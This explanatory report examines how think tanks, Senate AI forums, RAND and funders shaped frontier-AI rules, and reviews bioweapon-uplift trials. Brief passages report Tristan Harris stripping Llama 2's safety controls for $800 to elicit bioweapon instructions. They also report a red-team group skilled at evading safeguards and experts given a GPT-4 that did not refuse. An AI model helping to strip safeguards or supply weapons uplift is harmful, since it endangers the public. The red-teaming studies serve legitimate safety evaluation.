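# How think-tank forums and expert debates shape legislation on frontier AI models

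## How an expert argument can reach a bill

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws usually identify such models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Since about 2023, lawmakers in Washington, several American states and the European Union have worked on rules for these models. Much of their worry concerns misuse risk, the chance that a person uses a model to do serious harm, such as with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Most legislators lack the knowledge to judge that risk themselves, so they rely on people who have it or say they do. Many of those people make their case at expert forums, events where invited specialists argue about policy.

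Demand for such advice is high. Legislators in 48 states had already introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 when Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, published *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congressional offices that lack direction on AI will take it from someone else. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no further direction.

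### Think tanks and their money

Hammond works for a think tank, an organisation, usually a nonprofit, that pays researchers to study public policy and tries to get their conclusions adopted. The United States has more than 1,000 think tanks, according to *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a study by the Quincy Institute, which is itself a think tank and campaigns against a militarised foreign policy. Much of their work happens out of public view. Think-tank staff advise legislators' offices on pending bills, write questions for hearings, testify at those same hearings and sometimes help draft the bills.

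The Quincy researchers traced some of the money behind the 50 most prominent American think tanks. Over five years, foreign governments gave them more than $110 million and large defence contractors gave $34.7 million. The US government gave at least $1.49 billion, nearly all of it to the RAND Corporation, which does research directly for the government. Eighteen of the 50 named no donors. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports a wider survey, in which only 35% of North American respondents disclosed their funding, compared with 67% in Asia. Quincy found more disclosure among American think tanks, probably because it looked only at the best-known ones.

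These tallies mostly miss the donors who matter for AI, because Quincy counted governments and defence contractors but left out foundations, individuals and most private industry. The biggest private funder of work on AI safety is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest that relies partly on best guesses, estimates Coefficient's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026, though think tanks are only some of the recipients. AI companies also lobby in their own name. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million on lobbying on all subjects, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them.

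### Debates, workshops and commissioned panels

Forums differ in their audience and in the record they leave. A public debate between opponents produces a recording, some press coverage and arguments that anyone can quote, but the speakers are defending a position and seldom concede much. At a closed workshop, the organiser picks the guests and usually promises not to attribute remarks, so people can admit doubts, trade concessions and try out legal wording, but the workshop leaves little record. The Foundation for American Innovation's dinners for senior policymakers, and its trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, are among the more informal events of this type.

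A commissioned panel begins when a governor, a legislature or an agency asks named experts for a report, so somebody with power has an interest in the answer from the start. In 1972 Congress created a permanent body for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment. Committee leaders requested its studies, and a board of a dozen legislators balanced between the parties approved them. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up a technology team in 2019 to take over part of the job. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls that team "better than nothing". Private forums have more room in Washington because Congress's own capacity for this work is small.

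### From idea to signature

Anyone can propose an idea for a bill. In California, a person or group persuades a legislator to take up the idea, and the Legislative Counsel's office then drafts it as a bill, according to the California State Assembly's public guide. The outside group that brings the idea is called the bill's sponsor, and the legislator who carries it is called the author. In Congress, the "sponsor" is the legislator whose name is on the bill, as Micheli (2024) notes in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. An expert has the most freedom at the idea stage, because nobody has yet defended a position. A think tank that brings a problem, a remedy and a page of draft text gives the legislator something to edit.

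The bill then goes to a policy committee. Before the vote, legislative staff write a committee analysis, which explains what the bill does, cites evidence and lists supporters and opponents. Members hear witnesses and may amend the bill. The Wisconsin Legislature describes the same stage in its own guide, using the example of staff who find that similar measures have failed in scientific studies. So an expert can testify, get a paper into the staff analysis, or give a sympathetic member wording for an amendment. The analysis is the most useful of these for tracing influence because it is a dated public record of what members were given, though it does not show whether they read it.

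A policy committee's analysis is also an imperfect record of where a bill came from. According to an article in the California Globe, these analyses always list the sponsor. But an older KQED report, *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*, found that naming a sponsor was voluntary. It counted 712 bills with an identified sponsor in 2013–14, and everyone the reporter interviewed thought the true number was higher. An analysis that lists no sponsor is therefore weak evidence that legislators came up with the bill alone.

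Disclosure is also incomplete in congressional testimony. House rules require witnesses to fill in a form on possible conflicts of interest, but many don't. The Quincy researchers found that 34% of think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024 came from institutions that reveal no donors.

If the bill costs money, it goes next to a fiscal committee, where estimates of the burden on the state count for more than arguments about danger. The whole chamber then debates and votes on the bill. By now most members have a position, and experts mainly supply lines for speeches and open letters that one side can cite against the other. The second chamber repeats the sequence, and if it changes the text, the first must agree or the two must negotiate. Every round of amendment is another chance to change a definition or a number. The governor then signs the bill,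 lets it become law without a signature, or vetoes it, and two-thirds of the legislators in each house can override a veto. Experts who lost in the legislature can try again at this stage by appealing to the governor and a few advisers. Congress follows much the same process, with the president in the governor's role, though most federal bills never leave committee.

### Borrowed staff, press and cover

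One channel that runs alongside these stages is staff on loan. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress, a similar programme, announced 15 technologists for House and Senate offices in its list of 2026 placements, *Where They're Serving*. The federal Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets the government borrow people whose home institution still pays them.

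Critics think donors can influence AI policy through experts who take government jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Benjamin Buchanan moved from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to the Biden White House, where he worked on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it. The centre had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that AI fellows hired this way might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule, reported only to the president and senior White House staff, and used an authority that the Trump administration has also used. Horizon denies having policy goals or screening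 for ideology, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine of its fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The documents show who hired whom and who paid, but not that a donor gave instructions. The newspaper acknowledges this, noting that donors often back people who already agree with them.

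Press coverage is a less direct route. A remark at a debate becomes a headline, a constituent or colleague asks a legislator about it, and the legislator needs an answer. Expert debates can also provide political cover. A lawmaker who made up her mind months ago can point to a panel of professors and present the decision as theirs.

### What lawmakers do with research

The sociologist Carol Weiss spent much of her career studying the gap between producing research and using it. Her best-known paper on this, from 1979, lists seven meanings of "use", which later writers usually group into three. In direct use, which researchers hope for, a finding changes a decision. In conceptual use, research gradually changes how people understand a problem, and they may not remember where the idea came from. Symbolic use means citing evidence to support a decision already made, or commissioning a study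 to delay one.

Weiss thought direct use of research was rare because it depends on several conditions. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, there must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and a question that depends at least partly on information. The findings must also be clear and strong, reach those people while they are still deciding, and not conflict with powerful political interests. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" to expect commissioned studies to meet these conditions regularly. She thought conceptual use was far more common. In a 1977 line that Carrie Conaway quotes, Weiss wrote that officials use research less to reach solutions "than to orient themselves to problems".

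Congress fits that picture only in part. In *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, Weiss (1989) interviewed committee staff and found that they used analysis chiefly for political advantage, though they also took it seriously as a warning of trouble and as guidance on particular points. She saw little sign that it led anyone to rethink a problem, but interviews may undercount this because people are bad at recalling what changed their thinking. Staff gave more weight to information when they knew the source and understood its motives, which is a reason to hold dinners where they can get to know experts.

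More recent figures support this. In *Science communication in Congress*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2023) interviewed 58 congressional staff who handled energy, natural resources and science, and surveyed 68 scientists and engineers who had spent a year in Congress as fellows. According to Faunalytics' summary of the study, *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, staff used science to back an established position 73% of the time and to form a new one 19% of the time. For the fellows, the figures were 68% and 18%. The fellows found scientific information easier to handle than their colleagues did, but Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) write in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* that the institution limited what they could do with it. This matters to the dispute over borrowed staff because outsiders seem to work mostly on an office's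 existing agenda. However, energy is an unusually partisan subject, and offices without an agenda on AI may behave differently.

The parties also draw on different evidence. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, examined scientific papers cited in congressional reports and hearings from 1995 to the start of 2021 and in the publications of 121 think tanks. Only 6.7% of the papers were cited by sources on both the left and the right, compared with about 14% expected by chance. In computer science, the overlap was only 20 to 25% of the expected rate. Those records end before the debate over frontier models began.

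### Help for legislators who already agree

Experts can influence legislation even when their evidence mostly supports positions that lawmakers already hold, as Hall and Deardorff (2006) explain in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. They started from the puzzle that lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who agree with them, which makes no sense if the purpose is to buy votes or change minds. Think tanks add to the puzzle because legislators invite them in even though they have few votes or campaign dollars to offer.

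They argue that a legislator's scarcest resource is working capacity. She cares about many issues but has a small staff, so work on one leaves less time for the others. A lobbyist or think tank knows one subject well and provides free analysis, speeches, amendments and political intelligence to members who want the same outcome. In economic terms, this help shifts the legislator's budget line without changing her preferences.

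The effect of a think tank's help depends on the form it takes. Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week and spends a quarter of them, 10 hours, on AI. If a think tank saves the office four hours by writing a speech that the member was going to give anyway, and the office keeps its priorities in proportion, one of those hours goes to AI and three go elsewhere. If the think tank instead puts in an hour of its own for every hour that staff spend on AI, the same 10 staff hours yield 20 hours of work. The office then has a reason to shift still more time to AI, because each staff hour there produces twice as much work. Hall and Deardorff think this second arrangement, which they compare to a matching grant, is closer to real lobbying, since an outsider can't introduce an amendment and has to work through a member who can.

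The theory predicts that groups will help their strongest allies most, particularly committee leaders and others who can get things done, and will mostly leave opponents and the uncommitted alone. Hall and Deardorff allow that persuasion happens under conditions they consider uncommon. Frontier AI may be one of the exceptions. Hammond's callers have a boss who wants to act but no settled view of how, so whoever helps with the work may also supply the view. Experiments on legislators test persuasion more directly.

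### What the experts argue about

Arguments over frontier models mix four kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence.

Claims about what models can do are the easiest to check, because researchers can give the model the task and score the result. Claims about marginal risk concern what a model adds to the internet and other existing tools. The natural way to test them is an uplift study, which compares how people perform on a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without the model. Either kind of claim can easily be true without the other. A model may answer every virology question correctly and add little for a trained virologist, while a weaker one helps a novice who would have given up. A panellist who demonstrates a capability will often convince the audience of the added risk too, and studies of biological misuse are largely an attempt to measure the difference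 between capability and added risk.

Estimating a rule's cost means forecasting compliance work, delayed products and research that won't happen, and the companies that would bear the cost usually have the best data. Who should regulate is a different kind of question. It includes preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter, and the choice between a public agency and an independent verification organization, a private body approved by the government to check AI systems against safety standards. Evidence helps a little, but people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether California or the federal government should act.

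A clause can depend on more than one of these claims. Several bills apply to "catastrophic risk", which they define as harm above a stated number of deaths or amount of damage (the term in California's SB 1047 was "critical harm"). To support such a bill, a legislator has to believe that models could contribute to harm on that scale, that they add to the existing danger, and that the bill's duties justify the burden they impose.

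### Telling influence from coincidence

Four questions help to decide whether a forum changed a bill.

1. Did the forum come before the decision? The relevant date is when the author or governor settled the point, which can be weeks before the vote.
2. Does the legal text match what people said there? An odd number or an unusual definition is better evidence than a general idea such as transparency, which has many parents.
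3. Did lawmakers acknowledge it, in a committee analysis, a speech, a signing statement or an interview?
4. What else could explain the outcome? Candidates include lobbying, an earlier bill, a deal between the chambers, an election or an incident in the news.

A hypothetical case shows how the answers can mislead. In February, a trade association writes to the committee considering a state senator's AI bill. It offers to accept a requirement that developers report serious incidents within 72 hours if she drops a fine. Staff draft the clause that week, and one of them mentions the number to an expert, who proposes it at an institute's public debate in March. In May, the senator adds the clause to her bill, and her press release thanks the institute, because crediting experts looks better than crediting a trade association. The dates, the number and the press release all suggest that the debate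 produced the clause. Only answering the fourth question would reveal the real source, and only if somebody finds the letter.

A score can also understate a forum's influence. Suppose the same institute also held a closed workshop, where an engineer convinced a committee aide that a planned clause on audits could not work, and the aide cut it before the senator introduced the bill. The workshop would have changed the law more than the debate did, but nothing in the final text would match it, and nobody would credit it for the omission. A poor score is therefore weaker evidence that a closed workshop had no effect than that a public debate had none, because a public debate's effect would have more chances to leave a trace.

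## Washington in 2023: the Senate's AI forums and the executive order

In the autumn of 2023, outside experts had two ways to influence federal rules on AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, was holding closed meetings that he hoped would lead to legislation. President Biden's staff were writing an executive order, which directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had already warned lawmakers in April that people could misuse large models to develop "very capable" cyber and biological weapons, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023).

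### Nine closed meetings

Schumer announced his plan that June at a think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He argued that committee hearings alone were not enough and promised a series of "AI Insight Forums". Fortune (2023) reported that he defended the format by citing the need to hear from experts in a highly technical field. He compared it to the process behind the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that provided about $280 billion, much of it to support American semiconductor manufacturing. The organisers kept most of the press out to encourage frank talk and limit the grandstanding common at public hearings. Schumer and his three co-hosts, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, later also justified the forums by saying that AI does not fit the jurisdiction of any single committee.

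The first forum, on 13 September, brought Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and OpenAI's Sam Altman to the Capitol, and more than 60 senators attended. Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. He told reporters he took this as a message that Congress had to try to act (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). But the question was so broad that a guest could say yes and still oppose every bill then before Congress.

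Individual senators could not ask questions in the morning session, and Elizabeth Warren complained that her constituents had not sent her to Washington to sit silently. *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*, from the German Marshall Fund think tank, similarly argues that prepared remarks from chief executives do little for lawmakers who need to ask questions without fear of looking uninformed. There was more to debate at an ordinary hearing the day before. According to Mintz's *Leader Schumer Holds the Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023), witnesses there publicly discussed a framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had just published, which would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body.

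*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running list for the news site Tech Policy Press, is the best record of who attended. About 60% of the guests at the first forum were well-known figures from big technology companies, but later sessions were more mixed. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Her civil society category includes think tanks, unions and civil rights organisations. Judging by the affiliations she lists, people from think tanks filled about 20 of the 143 places at the second to ninth forums, though the number depends on how one distinguishes think tanks from campaign groups. These think tanks spanned the political range and included the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Brookings and the Center for American Progress.

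### An argument about an open model

The sharpest reported exchange came at the first forum and concerned Llama 2, a model Meta had released in July that anyone could download and modify. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology, said that his team had removed the model's safety controls in a few hours for $800, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon when prompted. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered that anyone could find that information on the internet.

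This account comes from two anonymous people familiar with the meeting, who spoke to the Washington Post for a story also published in the Press Herald. A later version, Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, reports that Zuckerberg's answer left the room laughing. Harris gave his side on a podcast for the Center for Humane Technology. Meta published Zuckerberg's prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), but it cannot show how he handled an interruption. There is no public transcript, so nobody outside the room can check the wording or the mood.

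Harris claimed that the model was capable of producing such instructions once someone had cheaply removed its safeguards. Zuckerberg disputed the marginal risk, saying that the instructions added nothing to what a search engine already offered. Both claims could be true. Harris's demonstration, as reported, did not show whether the instructions were accurate or whether a person following them would get any further than one without the model. Zuckerberg assumed that scattered information is as useful to a novice as a model that gathers it and answers questions. An uplift study could have tested that assumption, but the reports mention none from either side. Over the following months, RAND published a red-team experiment on the question, in which people played the attackers.

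Officials responded to the dispute over open models by asking for more study. In their later roadmap, the forum hosts asked Senate committees to look into the differences between closed and open release. Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to report on models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.

### Doomsday and defence

Far fewer senators attended the final two forums, on 6 December, than the earlier ones. Apart from the hosts, only two came to any part of the session on catastrophic risk, and five came to the one on national security.

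The session on catastrophic risk had 17 guests. Seven came from companies and investment firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz. Four came from universities, two from think tanks, and four from other nonprofits and a labour federation. Schumer began by giving each guest up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they put on artificial general intelligence turning out disastrously or well for humanity. One guest called it "kind of surreal" in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*.

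Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, put the chance of disaster in the double digits. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put it in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide. He also noticed that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Schumer told reporters that some people were less worried than he had expected.

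Probabilities given in thirty seconds are poor evidence for writing a law. A single number combines guesses about what models will be able to do, how people will use them and how governments will react, and two guests can reach the same figure for opposite reasons. A senator deciding whether to require safety tests before a model's release would need to see each guess separately. The guests later discussed biological and nuclear weapons, regulatory bodies and risk thresholds, and they spent the second hour on solutions, though some wanted more time for those.

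Miller thought the national security forum was perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Eleven of its 21 guests came from companies, investment firms and a trade association, and four came from think tanks. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice warned that Congress might exempt the security agencies from safeguards that applied elsewhere in government. Most of the discussion was about competition with China, procurement and spending, and Miller's list of topics does not include the misuse of frontier models by criminals or terrorists.

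Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words. He put the first questions to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and founder of a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Schmidt and most of the industry guests asked for more government money. Matthew Biggs, who leads a union of engineers, objected to "willy nilly throwing billions of dollars out the window". Schumer said afterwards that there was agreement on investing more in defence AI. He had framed the session that way before any guest spoke, so this looks more like symbolic use of experts than persuasion.

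### The roadmap and the missing laws

In May 2024 the four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page policy roadmap. They wrote that the forums, which included more than 150 experts, had helped inform it. Most of its recommendations encourage committees to "consider", "explore" or "develop" something. On frontier models, the senators acknowledged proposals to regulate by the amount of computation used in training but preferred rules based on what a system can do. Where tests could not measure capabilities directly, they suggested exploring "proxy metrics" for the time being. They also asked committees to work out when a law should require testing before release, a question the session on catastrophic risk might have helped to answer.

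The senators attribute the roadmap's most prominent number, at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, to the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Schmidt, who had chaired that commission, was a guest at the first forum. Schumer told reporters after that forum that "one person" in the room wanted $32 billion, and the figure appeared in the roadmap eight months later. At most, the forum gave an old recommendation a larger audience, although this sequence of events makes it easy to credit the forum with the figure itself.

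The senators mentioned six bills by number, including the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers shared access to computing power and data. None of the six had become law in its own right when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Congress had passed no law regulating frontier models. The law that may have resulted most directly from the roadmap is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The roadmap supports considering legislation on that subject, but victims and later the first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for the act, and it does not address frontier models.

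Much of Congress's work on AI in those months also began before the forums. Blumenthal and Hawley had released their framework before the first one, and in May Senator Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill on AI in political advertising. The hosts introduced their own bill around the time of the second forum, too early for the series to have shaped it much. Even if one of these measures had passed, there would have been little reason to credit the forums.

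Some of the forums' influence may be untraceable because the hosts chose not to claim credit. Rounds said in December that he and his colleagues had "five or six" bills in view but would not name them, because committees would be slower to accept ideas that somebody else claimed to own. "Let's forget about the pride of ownership," he said. A committee's failure to mention the forums is therefore weak evidence that they had no effect on it. Senators also reported learning from the forums, which is the kind of gradual conceptual use that Carol Weiss thought most common. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, had expected a "nothingburger" but said she learned a lot. Several participants told Axios that the meetings were helpful and brought together people who would not normally meet. Laura MacCleery of the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS was disappointed that they had led to little more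 than conversation.

### RAND and the executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023, between the second and third forums. On 1 November, Schumer held two more. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended one of them, had worried that the order would affect the discussion but said that "it did not at all".

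The executive order's main provision for frontier models was a duty to report. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order did not require a licence or allow officials to block a release.

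RAND staff contributed to the executive order. At an internal meeting that October, Matheny said RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner. In December, Politico reported that RAND personnel had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on section 4, but a RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited these reports in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He added that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress.

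That official was Jeff Alstott, who testified at a traditional open hearing of a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, six weeks before the order. The three witnesses listed were all from think tanks (U.S. Senate, 2023). In his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) suggested a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, which he described as several times larger than any AI system yet made. But he wanted the threshold to trigger a different duty, which was to maintain security procedures that would keep developers' models from being stolen or leaked.

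Cruz overstated how closely the order matched Alstott's six proposals. Their subjects overlap heavily, but the order's duties are mostly lighter. Alstott wanted owners of very large computing clusters to report them, secure them properly and check who was using them for large training runs. The order required reports on clusters and told the Commerce Department to propose a rule about foreign customers of American cloud companies. He wanted independent assessments of frontier models, with any that failed possibly being held back, but the order only required developers to report test results. His two proposals on gene synthesis, checking customers and screening what they buy, appear in the order as a screening framework that companies had to follow to sell to federally funded researchers. The order has no general counterpart to his remaining proposal, a safe harbour in which companies could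 share safety problems.

RAND therefore does well on three of the four questions for judging influence. Its people were advising the White House before the order was final, the order and Alstott's testimony contain exactly the same number, and Matheny acknowledged the connection, although he was an adviser and not one of the officials who took the advice. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Alstott and Matheny had both worked on technology policy at the White House before joining RAND, so Alstott may have been repeating a number that former colleagues were already discussing. The number is also a round figure just above the largest existing models, which several people could have picked independently. There is good evidence that RAND helped to write the reporting rules, but it cannot show that the order would have lacked them without RAND.

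RAND's role fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free labour for allies. The White House had already decided to act and had a deadline, so it could use draft text immediately. Schumer's guests, by contrast, offered general views to a Senate that had not settled on a bill.

### A threshold that outlived its order

A president can issue an executive order faster than Congress can pass a law, but a later president can rescind it just as quickly. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that an order of June 2026 brought back some of the Biden order's tasks in similar form. The new order expands voluntary government oversight of frontier models for national security purposes but does not introduce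 formal licensing.

The 10^26 figure outlasted the reporting duty. California legislators used it in SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, and New York legislators used it in the RAISE Act. Both states thus based their rules on compute, whereas the Senate hosts had preferred a rule based on capabilities. Compute is more practical for legislation because developers can estimate it before training a model, but they have to build and test the model to learn its capabilities.

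### Did funders buy access?

Cruz's main complaint was about money. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave RAND $16 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy said $5.5 million of this was for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and he put it towards a technology policy training programme and a research fund for policymakers. The other $10.5 million, also for him to spend at his discretion, arrived in October, the month of the order, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). That autumn, Matheny was also one of five trustees on a body that oversees Anthropic. Cruz argued that established AI companies stood to benefit from the order and had connections to the people who helped write it.

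Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although Moskovitz, its main donor, did invest early in Anthropic. The $16 million was also small compared with RAND's government income, which was nearly $300 million a year by the Quincy Institute's figures. But money that a chief executive can spend as he likes probably matters more to a new programme than its share of the budget suggests. Matheny had a plain conflict of interest, whatever his motives, because RAND was helping to write reporting rules for Anthropic, which he helped to oversee.

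The claim that the order protected big companies from competition is weaker. The 10^26 threshold put the burden on the largest developers and spared nearly everyone else. It might have discouraged a future challenger, but in 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI were far more likely to cross it than any start-up. Alstott and Matheny also had White House contacts from earlier jobs, which could explain their access without the grants. The money may still have mattered by paying for RAND staff and research that would not otherwise have existed. RAND's standard answer to such concerns, given in a footnote to Alstott's testimony, is that it screens projects for conflicts of interest, requires staff to disclose theirs and publishes its sources of research funding.

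The same objection applies to the Horizon fellowships, which place technology specialists in government. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, another Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, gave $11.8 million in 2023. The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out that Open Philanthropy was also an early backer of OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funders have a stake.

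Horizon's critics can point to at least one suggestive case. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. Horizon replies that its fellows and donors hold a range of political views, and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. This makes a common party line unlikely, but a funder could still shape policy simply by supplying many inexpensive specialists on one subject.

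Donors with other views on AI have used similar arrangements. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discussed a Politico report that Schmidt's philanthropy had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies at the time. The problem is that the system lets private donors pay for public expertise, whichever policy they favour.

One remedy is for Congress to employ more experts itself. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer in 2026 that privately funded fellowships were broadly good, but asked why Congress relies on the private sector for people it "can just hire". In 2018, he and Zach Graves, who later represented the Foundation for American Innovation at one of Schumer's forums, proposed a new version of the Office of Technology Assessment. The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed,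 or about $45 million in today's money, and Graves thinks an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. The technology team at Congress's auditor has grown from 49 people to more than 100.

Germany kept its parliamentary technology office and had a study of generative AI ready six months after ChatGPT's launch. Even Graves's higher figure for Congress would be a tiny part of federal spending. Kosar thinks the obstacle is political, because voters tend to believe Congress already has too many staff and few members want to argue for more.

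## The biological weapons claim and the studies behind it

Experts who warn lawmakers about misuse most often say that a chatbot could help someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon. Tristan Harris made a similar argument about Llama 2 at Schumer's first forum, and RAND tested the idea on the models available that summer.

The claim holds only if several conditions are all met. The model must be able to supply the relevant biological information. The user must get it to answer, notice when an answer is wrong, and do better than with a search engine. The user must then succeed in the laboratory, where people can follow correct instructions and still fail. Most studies test only one or two of these conditions, and meeting one is weak evidence about the others.

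### Two trials in early 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest describe a RAND study in which researchers played the attackers. Teams of three had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per person, to plan an attack on behalf of an imaginary group such as a doomsday cult. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, making 12 main teams in total. RAND wanted each team to include somebody with relevant biology experience, so the study was not mainly a test of novices.

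Four biologists and four security specialists scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), argued over their differences and scored again. RAND combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product. This gives a plan that is weak in either area a lower score than an ordinary average would. For example, a plan with a 9 for operations and a 1 for biology gets 3 instead of 5.

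Plans made with only the internet averaged 3.52, and plans made with a model averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No plan reached the satisfactory range. An extra team skilled at getting around safeguards got the highest score, 5.24, but fewer experts had scored its plan, and Mouton and colleagues attributed the score mostly to careful reading of academic papers. Users of one of the two models complained that it refused many of their questions, so the trial partly measured its safeguards.

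With only 12 teams, RAND could not have detected a modest benefit from using a model. Its published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The trial is more informative about the quality of the plans. Even if the true benefit had been 0.8 points, the average plan would still have had multiple flaws.

OpenAI ran a larger trial with GPT-4, then its best model, and reported the results in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks in a session of up to five hours, and graders did not know who had used the model. Average accuracy was 0.88 points out of 10 higher for experts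 with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

That verdict depended on how OpenAI adjusted for comparing the groups on many outcomes. The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely one is to look impressive by chance, so researchers require stronger evidence for each. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one. The experts' larger gain may be due as much to the lack of refusals as to their training.

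OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", but warned that in this field a false negative could do far more harm than a false alarm. Neither trial involved laboratory work. Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March that the findings "should not be considered conclusive" and suggested using them to design better experiments.

### What an open model adds

RAND and OpenAI both compared models with the internet. Researchers led from Stanford and Princeton applied the same idea to open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the question for policy is marginal risk, and proposed a procedure for assessing it. The proceedings of a conference at Columbia, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), list its six steps:

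1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Present evidence of what releasing the weights would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
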